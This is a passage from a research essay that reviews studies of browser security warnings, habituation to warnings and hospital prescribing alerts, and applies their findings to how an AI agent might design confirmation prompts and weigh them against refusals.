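Until 2013, most of the evidence came from laboratories. In experiments on certificate warnings, usually more than half of the participants clicked through, and in one case all of them did. But in one of these studies, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings during ordinary browsing. Chrome and Firefox collect usage statistics from users who agree to share them. Akhawe and Felt used these statistics to count how often each warning appeared and how often the user went ahead. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows the click-through rates.

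| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain. It comes from a pre-release version of the browser, and Akhawe and Felt recorded only about 11,000 of these warnings, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome.

For malware and phishing, adherence is a fair estimate of the catch rate. Nearly all of these warnings are correct, and few people want an infected computer or a stolen password, so almost everyone who turns back has avoided something they didn't want. By this estimate, users caught between 77 and 93 percent of the dangerous visits. In the archive example, a prompt needed a catch rate of about 54 percent to beat a refusal that had no downside, and these warnings would easily exceed that.

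The same reasoning doesn't work for certificate warnings, because nobody knows how many of them were false alarms. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20 percent of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off a false warning because of a configuration mistake. If nearly all of Chrome's certificate warnings were false alarms, a 70 percent click-through rate could reflect good judgement.

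Some technically skilled groups clicked through more often. Among Firefox users, those on Linux ignored 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for those on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People who ran the daily test version of Chrome ignored 54.8 percent of malware warnings. But in Chrome, Linux users ignored fewer malware warnings than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skill may make people more willing to take the risk. If so, users of coding agents may be more likely to ignore warnings, because many of them are programmers.

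Akhawe and Felt also timed the decisions on Chrome's certificate warning. Of the people who clicked through, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who left took longer, and 47 percent of them left within 3.5 seconds. Hardly anyone looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

Yet the specific error did seem to affect people's decisions when they could see it. Chrome named the certificate error in the first paragraph of its warning, and users clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the details to its final dialog box, where about 80 to 88 percent of people went ahead for every common type of error. An agent that has found a lease in the archive should therefore mention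 it in the first sentence of the warning, since few people will open a "details" link.

### Why Chrome users ignored more certificate warnings

Chrome and Firefox gave their users much the same message about certificates, but their click-through rates differed by 37 percentage points. Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this explains the gap. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required one more click than Firefox, and its users still proceeded more often. Also, about 85 percent of the Firefox users who reached the final certificate dialog confirmed it.

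Another explanation is that Firefox, by default, permanently remembered a decision to proceed, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two sites that trigger warnings, leaves one and visits the other nine times. In Firefox, that user sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, the same user sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90 percent. Chrome's policy also added false alarms, since a site that someone visits nine times is probably harmless, and these may have made people pay less attention.

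Chrome also came with a list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, where users couldn't bypass a certificate error. These blocks made up 20 percent of its certificate warnings, compared with 1 percent in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rates, which may have removed the cases where Chrome users would have been most careful. They estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap, assuming nobody would have clicked through on those sites.

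That leaves the appearance and wording of the warnings. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and had the word "Untrusted" in its title. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested these features in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014) by putting a copy of the Firefox warning into Chrome. For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some of its users to the standard warning or to one of six experimental designs. The data cover 130,754 warnings.

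| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Standard Chrome warning | 67.9% |
| With a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of the Firefox warning | 56.1% |
| Firefox copy without the human figure | 55.9% |
| Firefox copy in Google's house style | 55.8% |

The Firefox design lowered the click-through rate by about 12 points, and neither the picture nor the styling was responsible. The copy lacked Firefox's final dialog box, where about 15 percent of people had turned back. Felt and colleagues estimate that adding it would have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design therefore explains 12 to 20 of the 37 points, or a third to a half of the gap. The researchers suspect that the text, layout or default button mattered, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

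In the experiment's copied warning, people had to click "I Understand the Risks" before the button to proceed appeared, and 98 percent of those who did then proceeded. The real Firefox dialog had more technical content and stopped more people, so an extra step may need some complexity to have any effect. An agent that follows every yes with "Are you sure?" would probably prevent very few mistakes. The experiment didn't test harder steps, such as making the user type a folder's name.

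*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) later studied how long a browser should remember a user's decision to proceed past a warning. Eight major browsers had four different policies. Repeating a warning that the user considers false makes the browser less credible, but remembering the answer forever makes one mistake permanent. The same trade-off applies to the time limits on an agent's approvals. Weinberger and Felt compared six policies in a field experiment over several months and found substantial differences, so stored decisions plausibly account for part of the remaining gap.

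### Warnings about familiar sites

People are less willing to believe a warning about a site they know. Almuhimedi and colleagues analysed 3,875,758 malware warnings from 28 days in early 2014. Chrome users clicked through 25.4 percent of the warnings about sites in their browsing history, but 13.1 percent of those about sites they hadn't visited. The daily rate varied from about 9 to 17 percent for new sites and from about 16 to 54 percent for familiar ones.

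Almuhimedi and colleagues couldn't explain these swings, but two incidents in February 2013 suggest that other people's opinions influence whether users heed warnings. On February 4, a problem at an advertising network caused malware warnings on several major news sites. The network called them a false alarm, news outlets repeated this, and users clicked through 15 percent of that day's warnings. Five days later, a similar problem affected YouTube and ABC News. News stories and social media posts urged people to obey the warnings, and the click-through rate fell to 8 percent. The researchers acknowledge that two incidents can't establish a cause.

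They also surveyed nearly 1,400 people online about hypothetical warnings. In the version that asked people what they themselves would do, 37 percent said they would continue to YouTube and 3 percent to an obscure blog. Across all versions, 77 percent thought ignoring the warning about the blog would most likely infect their computer, but only 34 percent thought so about YouTube. One participant would "assume that the malware block is in error". Others trusted their antivirus software or their Mac to protect them, though that protection might fail.

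The warning already included a sentence to tell users that a site they had visited safely before could now be dangerous. Participants may have skipped it or found it unconvincing. Almuhimedi and colleagues recommend using a separate warning for well-known sites to acknowledge that the site is normally safe and explain that someone has temporarily compromised it.

Most of an agent's warnings concern things the user knows well, such as their own folders, contacts and accounts. An archive that someone has kept for eleven years is familiar to them, like YouTube and unlike the blog. The agent could use the same remedy by agreeing that the archive is mostly newsletters and then pointing out the signed lease among them.

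### Did the new warning inform people or steer them?

Google replaced Chrome's certificate warning in August 2014. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes two goals for the new version: helping users understand the threat well enough to make an informed decision and, if that failed, leading confused users to safety.

The old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a long paragraph about credentials and operating systems. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The new layout had a bright blue button that took the user back to safety, while the link to the site was plain grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that visual cues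 promote the choice the designer recommends.

To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the layout, they tested four versions on users of pre-release Chrome.

| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new layout raised it by another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent. It was still 61 percent several months later, so novelty probably wasn't the main cause.

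Comprehension hardly improved. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys that showed the text of different browsers' warnings in a neutral layout. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2 percent answered correctly, up from 37.7 percent with the old, but guessing would have produced 50 percent.

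Another question was what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18 percent chose the correct answer, bank statements, with either version of the text. Most people chose everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. They were better at judging false alarms. With every version of the text, they correctly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a movie site.

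The best explanation for the rise in adherence is therefore that the design steered people. However, the survey respondents weren't facing a real warning, so we can't tell from their answers what any particular Chrome user understood. The button to proceed was also slightly larger when the new text appeared in the old layout, which may have hidden some of the text's effect. And a user who understands only that the browser's maker advises against proceeding has still learned something relevant. But by Feinberg's standard, the new warning did little to make people's choices more voluntary, because it got many more of them to turn back without teaching them many more facts.

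Steering users is easier to defend for certificate errors than for most decisions, because few users can assess the risk themselves and going back is usually a minor inconvenience. Even so, Felt and colleagues consider comprehension more important than adherence, and they worry about getting people to turn back by confusing or tricking them. They monitored Chrome's help forum and saw no complaints from users who couldn't find the hidden link, but they couldn't count those who gave up or changed browsers. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) makes comprehension and adherence harder to separate, because it defines adherence as an "informed, pro-safety choice" and then explains this as not proceeding to a potentially unsafe site.

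The higher adherence rate also doesn't measure how many attacks the warning stopped. If five of 100 certificate warnings involve a real attack, and 62 people turn back instead of 37, at most five of the additional 25 have escaped an attack. The other 20 or more have given up a harmless visit, at least for the moment.

An agent could use the same design, with a large blue "Keep archive" button and the option to delete hidden behind "Advanced". Suppose this stopped a quarter of the people who would otherwise have said yes, whether or not they would have regretted it. With the earlier figures for the archive and a catch rate of 60 percent, it would prevent about $1.00 of expected loss per prompt but cost about $1.20 in abandoned deletions that users wanted. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, it would prevent about $2.16 for the same cost. Steering users indiscriminately in effect refuses some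 of them, so it is worthwhile in roughly the same cases as refusal, and anyone who objects to refusing a lawful order has much the same reason to object to this design.

### Why people go ahead

Usage statistics don't record why people obey or ignore a warning. For *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment a real warning appeared. The users' reasons were varied and depended on the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, explained most of the poor decisions.

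Reeder and colleagues conclude that further progress will require fixing many smaller misunderstandings, each tied to a particular context. This fits the earlier findings about familiar sites and antivirus software, and it gives some hope for agents, which can adapt a warning to the situation. The survey method can miss thoughtless clicks, because someone who clicked without thinking may not realise it and may give a sensible reason when asked.

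### How Chrome warns in 2026

Chrome now also asks before it opens a site over HTTP, which, unlike HTTPS, does not encrypt the connection. For years, Chrome only labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure" in the address bar. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of that label: people can overlook it, it never appears during brief redirects, and it comes only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

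Chrome 154 made the new warning the default for all users in autumn 2026. The warning explains that attackers could see or change information sent between the user and the site, and offers two buttons, "Continue to site" and "Return". It is a permission prompt, since Chrome shows it without having detected an attack.

Google waited to introduce such a prompt until it would be rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for about 30 to 45 percent of page loads in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by around 2020. Even then, a warning for every unencrypted page would have interrupted most people regularly. Chrome therefore doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where an attacker would already have to be on the local network. Once a user agrees to visit a site, Chrome asks again only if they haven't visited it for at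 least two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

In a trial before the release, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95 percent of users saw fewer than three. In early data from the full release, nearly 95 percent of desktop users see none in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. Mobile users see even fewer.

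These figures measure how often Chrome interrupts people, not how people respond. Davitt and Murdoch, in *HTTPS-Only Modes*, found little or no research on how users react to this type of warning. A click-through rate alone wouldn't be enough to judge those reactions, because most unencrypted connections aren't under attack, which makes most of the warnings false alarms.

Chrome is also adding site warnings as part of its protection against scams, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections*. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from March 15, 2027, full-page warnings will appear for sites whose certificates depend on P-256, an older type of cryptographic key. These warnings will appear even if nobody is attacking the site, so the number of false alarms will depend partly on how quickly site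 owners replace their certificates.

### From a stranger's website to the user's own instruction

Browser records show what millions of people did with real warnings, when they had their own reasons to continue and no researcher was present. They can also show which warning design changes behaviour more, because a browser can assign designs at random. For certificate warnings, they can't show whether a particular click was a mistake, or whether people were more careful when the danger was real. The records cover only people who agreed to share their data. Akhawe and Felt think these people may be more inclined to click through, in which case the true click-through rates are somewhat lower.

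Applying the results to agents is harder, because a browser usually warns about somebody else's website. People who turn back from an infected page can often find the same song or recipe elsewhere, but people who cancel the deletion of a mail archive still have a full account. They also chose the archive themselves and gave the order a few seconds earlier, so they have more reason to think the warning is mistaken. Both differences suggest that people would heed an agent's warning less often than a browser's malware warning.

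An agent has a clear advantage over a browser because it can give a specific warning. A certificate error shows only that the browser couldn't verify the connection, so the browser has to show almost the same text to everyone. Felt and colleagues suggested making warnings much more concrete, for example by displaying the user's own Facebook login details when the error is on Facebook, but didn't test this. An agent that has searched the archive can give the name and date of the lease.

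An agent's warnings have to be credible to have this benefit. People usually heed Safe Browsing's warnings because its list is almost always right. Even so, some people in the survey by Almuhimedi and colleagues confused its malware warnings with certificate warnings, which they had learned to regard as false alarms. Google responded by giving the two warnings different colours. Users could likewise confuse an agent's specific warnings with its routine permission prompts if the two look alike.

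## Experiments on why people stop reading warnings

Browser records show how often people go ahead after a warning, but rarely whether they read it. Someone who clicks through may have stopped noticing the warning, or may have read it and decided it was wrong. Experiments can help separate these two explanations.

### Habituation and disbelief

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a form of learning. When a person first sees something, the brain forms a model of it. The brain then unconsciously compares what the person sees later with this model, and responds less when they match. If the thing looks different, attention returns. The model also fades during a break, so the response partly recovers when the thing reappears.

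Habit and habituation are different, though both can lead a person to click through a warning. A habit is an automatic action a person has learned to perform on a cue, such as pressing Enter whenever a box appears. Habituation affects attention and doesn't require the person to do anything. Vance and colleagues note that researchers have found habituation in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones.

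People can also ignore a warning for a good reason. If an agent has warned a user about 150 deletions and none did any harm, the user may conclude that the next one is probably harmless. This "crying wolf" effect doesn't depend on a loss of attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (*Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*) observe that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant. Eargle (*Security Messages*, 2017) compared groups facing different penalties for ignoring warnings and concluded that people mostly weigh the risk against what they stand to gain.

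Researchers can distinguish habituation from disbelief by changing how a warning looks while keeping its message and accuracy the same. People who had stopped noticing the warning should start paying attention again, but a new colour shouldn't persuade those who had stopped believing it. Researchers could also keep the look and make the warnings more accurate. People who had stopped believing them should then gradually start to trust them, but people who no longer look may not notice the improvement. Asking people afterwards what the warning said also helps, since someone who read it and disagreed can usually answer.

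### What happens in the brain

Researchers based mainly at Brigham Young University have measured habituation to warnings with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned 25 people and found that attention-related brain regions habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing than to conventional ones. They then used mouse movements as a substitute measure of attention in 80 people on their own computers and found the same pattern.

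*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier studies with eye tracking, mouse tracking and fMRI all found less attention to warnings after only two or three exposures. Kirwan and colleagues tested whether the response kept falling after that. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each and in random order. Another 20 screenshots appeared only once, to check that people weren't just getting tired.

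Repetition affected activity in 15 brain regions. Activity fell steadily in 13 and rose in the other two, which belong to a network that is more active when the mind wanders. The effects were large. In each region, repetition accounted for 30 to 56 percent of the variation that other factors didn't explain. Some regions, including one linked to the anticipation of bad events, responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots. But in those regions the responses to both declined by about the same amount, so an alarming message seems to offer little protection against habituation.

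Vance and colleagues extended this work over five days. They scanned 15 people at the same time each day while a camera recorded their eye movements. The participants saw 40 warnings, each four times a day, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest switched between four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per image on Monday to about 7.4 on Friday. Within a day, each repetition lowered the count by about a quarter of a fixation, or roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth showing. Overnight, people regained 0.37, about half of the day's loss. Vance and colleagues reported an effect size of d = 0.23 for this recovery, which is small by the usual standards. The recovery also shrank as the week went on,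 and the brain scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day.

Attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week, than attention to the unchanging ones. It didn't recover any better overnight.

These experiments measure attention well but don't test decisions. Participants viewed 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, which is unlike normal computer use, and nothing bad could happen to them. A shorter look also isn't necessarily worse, because a person who recognises a warning may respond correctly at a glance.

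### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with students to find out whether people also make worse decisions. Every weekday for three weeks, each student picked three apps from a list of ten, installed them on their own Android phone and ranked them. The researchers had built the app store but told the students that it was unaffiliated and that its apps might be unsafe.

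Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The rules barred the students from installing any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. Approving a risky app was therefore a mistake under these rules, so adherence is a reasonable measure of the catch rate here.

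The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a risky permission. The warning always had the same design for 55 students and changed each time among 16 designs, half of them animated, for the other 47.

Both groups at first rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55 percent in the group with the fixed design and 76 percent in the group with the changing design. In the statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7 percent with the fixed design and 1.2 percent with the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, though this estimate is imprecise.

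In the archive example, asking beats a refusal with no downside only if the catch rate is above 54 percent. The fixed warning's catch rate started far above that level but was barely above it after 15 working days, with fewer than five warnings a day. A coding agent that asks before every shell command could easily produce that many in an hour.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the crying wolf effect could also explain the decline, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app. They reply that this was true of both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher with the changing design. Disbelief alone can't easily explain the 21-point difference between the groups. But adherence also fell by 11 points with the changing design, which could be due to disbelief, boredom with the task or habituation to the variations themselves.

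The experiment was more artificial than ordinary phone use because the students were doing an assigned task and the four risky permissions don't exist in Android. More than a third of the warnings were about a real violation of the rules, whereas an agent's user may answer hundreds of harmless prompts before one that matters, so their attention could fall further.

### When one dialog teaches people to ignore another

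Habituation can spread to things that look alike, which researchers call generalization. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to heed it. The researchers attributed this to generalization, not tiredness. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notification.

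A longer 2025 paper with the same main title reports two field experiments and an fMRI study. Vance and colleagues argue that generalization can happen even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. They also found that generalization decreases when warnings look different from notifications or require a different response.

An agent's routine permission prompts could therefore weaken a specific warning, even one the user has never seen before. After a few hundred boxes asking "Run this command?", the user may treat a similar box about the lease as another routine prompt. Asking users whether they know the difference between the two prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because they probably do.

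A familiar look can also directly make people more likely to approve a dialog. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to agree when the dialog used polite requests or button labels that suggested a voluntary decision, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from social psychology. The more a dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that people must accept before installing software, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that licence agreements have trained people to accept such dialogs blindly.

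Böhme and Köpsell had a very large sample of users making a real decision, but they inferred the training from people's responses instead of creating it in the experiment. They judged how carefully people were deciding by response times and visits to the help page. A label that suggests a voluntary decision may also remind people that they are allowed to say no, which is a sensible reason to agree less often. Under either explanation, a high approval rate doesn't show that a prompt is clear.

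Past warnings also influenced participants in an older laboratory experiment on certificate warnings, *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine and colleagues, 2009). According to Vance and colleagues' summary, participants remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk or the context had changed. Most participants ignored the warnings, but when Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, many of those who ignored them said it was because they were in a laboratory.

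People seem to take more risks when the danger isn't theirs. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes a banking experiment in which two thirds of the participants playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. The low adherence in *Crying Wolf* is therefore poor evidence of how people behave at home. Participants' explanations of their own behavior aren't much better evidence. In another laboratory study, 81 percent ignored a warning about a download, and 56 percent of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may have been right, but people can't observe habituation in themselves because it is unconscious, and "I see these all the time" could equally mean that they didn't believe the warning.

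### Making people look at the important part

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to direct people's attention to the one piece of text that mattered for a decision, using features they call attractors. Some attractors only changed the appearance, for example by showing the text in yellow on black. Others disabled the risky button until some time had passed or the user had done something, such as swiping the mouse across the text or retyping it. The safe option was always available.

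They tested attractors in two experiments with people they had hired online to review games. The researchers secretly owned one of the game sites. In the first experiment, the site asked people to install a plugin, and the dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, a game asked for permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. Each person saw only one dialog. In the first experiment, 2,277 people reached the decision, and in the second, 573 did. The table shows some of the results.

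| Request and dialog | Agreed when harmless | Agreed when suspicious | Agreed when suspicious and couldn't identify the danger sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install plugin, standard dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Install plugin, retype publisher | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Grant access, standard dialog | 57% | 51% | 42% |
| Grant access, ten-second delay | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| Grant access, retype permission | 23% | 7% | 0% |

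With the standard dialog, the fake publisher made almost no difference. Of the 53 people who installed its software, 44 couldn't pick out its name from a list afterwards. Retyping halved the installations, and 23 of the 31 people who went ahead recognised the fake name. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd spelling but installed the software anyway often said they trusted their antivirus to protect them. By Feinberg's standard, retyping made the remaining approvals more voluntary, which the redesigned Chrome certificate warning had largely failed to do.

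Retyping can also put people off harmless actions. It barely reduced approvals of the harmless plugin but more than halved approvals of the harmless cookie. The animated highlight with a ten-second delay reduced approvals of harmless and suspicious actions by similar amounts, so making the action tedious accounted for much of its effect. The groups in the second experiment were small, often about 30 people, so these percentages are rough.

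In the archive case, a prompt that catches 60 percent of regrettable deletions leaves an expected loss of $4.00 per prompt. If retyping worked as it did for the plugin, it would prevent about $1.90 of that loss and cost about 30 cents in abandoned deletions that users wanted. If it worked as it did for the file permission, it would prevent about $3.40 and cost about $2.85. Both results are better than that of the hypothetical "Keep archive" button. These estimates leave out the time spent typing and assume that the retyped text describes the danger.

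Each person in these two experiments saw only one dialog, so the results don't show what happens after many. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, the important field held only a count of the dialogs answered, and "Yes" was the only available answer. Then, without notice, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The researchers measured what share of the 872 people who completed the task pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

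| Dialog | Noticed the change at once |
|---|---|
| Standard dialog | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 15% |
| Animated highlight, then swipe | 44% |
| Text appears gradually | 56% |
| Animated highlight with a delay | 59% |
| Swipe across the text | 58% |
| Retype the text | 74% |

The yellow text worked well with people who saw it once but was almost useless after many repetitions. People using the standard dialog saw it far more times than people who had to wait or type, so the researchers added a group that saw it only about 22 times. That group did no better, with 13 percent noticing. People seem to have stopped reading well before the twenty-second dialog.

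This experiment couldn't show how much attention people had lost, because everyone had already seen many dialogs. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) replicated it with additional groups that saw fewer. Without an attractor, more repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to a third. Some attractors also became less effective with repetition. Only the two that forced people to interact with the changed text showed no decline. Swiping and retyping require this interaction, whereas a delay lets people look elsewhere until the button works.

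Pressing "No" in these experiments ended a dull task early, so people who found the attractors annoying had more reason to look for a way out, which could exaggerate the attractors' benefit. Responding to a dialog that counts clicks is also very different from making a decision about one's own files.

### Designing prompts that people keep reading

Asking less often is the most direct remedy, and the laboratory evidence for it is strong. The threefold decline in *Harder to Ignore?* came from repetition within one session, and attention recovered after a day without warnings, in both the scanner and the three-week field test. But everyone in the field test saw roughly the same number of warnings, so it can't show how much better people would have decided with one warning a day instead of five. Fewer prompts also won't help much if the agent drops the wrong ones.

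The timing of a prompt also matters. In *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016), the security company Sophos describes research on interruptions, which found that people do worse when they handle two tasks at once, even if neither is hard. Unlike habituation, this problem can affect the first warning a person sees. A deletion can usually wait, so an agent could ask about it after the user has finished typing an email.

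Changing the appearance of a warning has the best long-term evidence, since it kept adherence higher for three weeks, though it only slowed the decline. In the field test, warnings with a fixed appearance listed different permissions each time, yet adherence to them still fell to 55 percent. An agent's warnings may therefore lose users' attention even though each one names a different file or command. Constantly changing their appearance may have a drawback that the experiment didn't measure, because users who never learn what a genuine prompt looks like may find it harder to spot a fake one.

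It may be simpler to use a plain, consistent design for routine prompts and reserve a distinctive one for specific warnings. This follows from the work on generalization, but it would work only while the distinctive warnings stayed rare. A specific warning should also not have a highlighted "Yes" button, because Machuletz and Böhme (2019) found in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* that people who saw a default button in a cookie dialog agreed to more uses of their data, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

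For the most serious actions, the agent can require a step that involves the specific risk. A user who had to type the folder's name would notice a wrong folder but not a forgotten lease. To catch that, the agent would have to ask the user to type "lease". Such steps get faster with practice. In the five-minute experiment, the median time for a swipe dropped from 37 seconds at first to under five, though the swipe still added three or four seconds to each dialog.

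The main weakness of the evidence for forced actions is that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested them only within single sessions, the longest with a few dozen repetitions. Someone who retypes file names every day for months may learn to copy the letters without thinking about the file.

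## Hospital trials that compared a warning with a block

None of the experiments described so far compared a warning with a refusal, but hospital trials have come closer. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous orders, and researchers have randomly assigned some doctors to a near-block and others to a warning that left the decision with them. The trials involved trained doctors placing real orders, so wrongly giving or withholding a drug could hurt a patient.

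### How a prescribing alert works

In most hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer. The software checks each order against the patient's record, including other medicines, allergies and test results. It shows an alert if the order matches a rule, such as one against combining two drugs that interact badly. Emily Powers and colleagues at Yale reported in *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) that 6 to 8 percent of orders trigger an alert.

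A passive alert displays information without interrupting the doctor. A soft stop interrupts, but the doctor can override it, usually by acknowledging it or entering a reason. A hard stop blocks the order, either completely or until someone else approves it. A soft stop resembles an agent that warns and then complies, and a hard stop resembles one that refuses.

These alerts are more specific than a permission prompt because the rule describes a known danger. But the rule usually can't account for why the doctor chose the drug or whether the patient has already taken the combination safely for years.

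### Blocking a blood thinner and an antibiotic

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often sold as Bactrim, are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Between August 2006 and February 2007, a team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested what it called a "nearly hard stop" against this combination. Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system, describes this as a block that clinicians could bypass only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

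The trial, at two Philadelphia hospitals, randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, into two groups. When clinicians in the intervention group ordered the combination, they saw a pop-up message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could override the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection, or by phoning the pharmacist. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the interaction.

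The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 percent). Even at the smallest effect within the trial's confidence interval, the block cut the odds of reordering to about a third of the control group's.

The trial compared the block with a phone call, so it doesn't show how much better a block works than a soft stop on the screen. The ten-minute limit may also have understated the effect of the calls, since a pharmacist who phoned after fifteen minutes could still have changed the prescription. The share of desired responses doesn't measure how often errors were caught, because a clinician who gave up a justified order still counted as a success. Penn Medicine says about 300 of its patients a year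 receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

The block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist. None of the four patients was harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had initially rejected the study because its members were so sure the block would work that they thought it unethical to leave the control group without it.

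*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's PSNet, reports that the hospitals abandoned the alert.

It is unclear whether the block did more harm than good. If the intervention group had responded like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have ended in a desired response. The block therefore stopped about 85 more orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. It was worthwhile if the average delay did less than 21 times as much harm as the average extra order would have done. David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, argued in an accompanying editorial that the patients whose antibiotic came late faced a greater risk from the delay than from the combination, but he didn't claim that the risk was 21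 times greater. The trial can't settle the question because its main result concerned orders, not bleeding.

### Asking for a reason

The Pennsylvania researchers also tested a much weaker obstacle. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, a combination that can also cause bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to the hospital's existing passive alert or to a new one that required a response. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the new alert made the prescriber pause and enter a "reason for override". The researchers expected this to make clinicians significantly less likely to prescribe the combination.

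| | Near-block | Required reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug ordered with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Anti-inflammatory painkiller |
| Control group | Phone call from a pharmacist | Passive alert |
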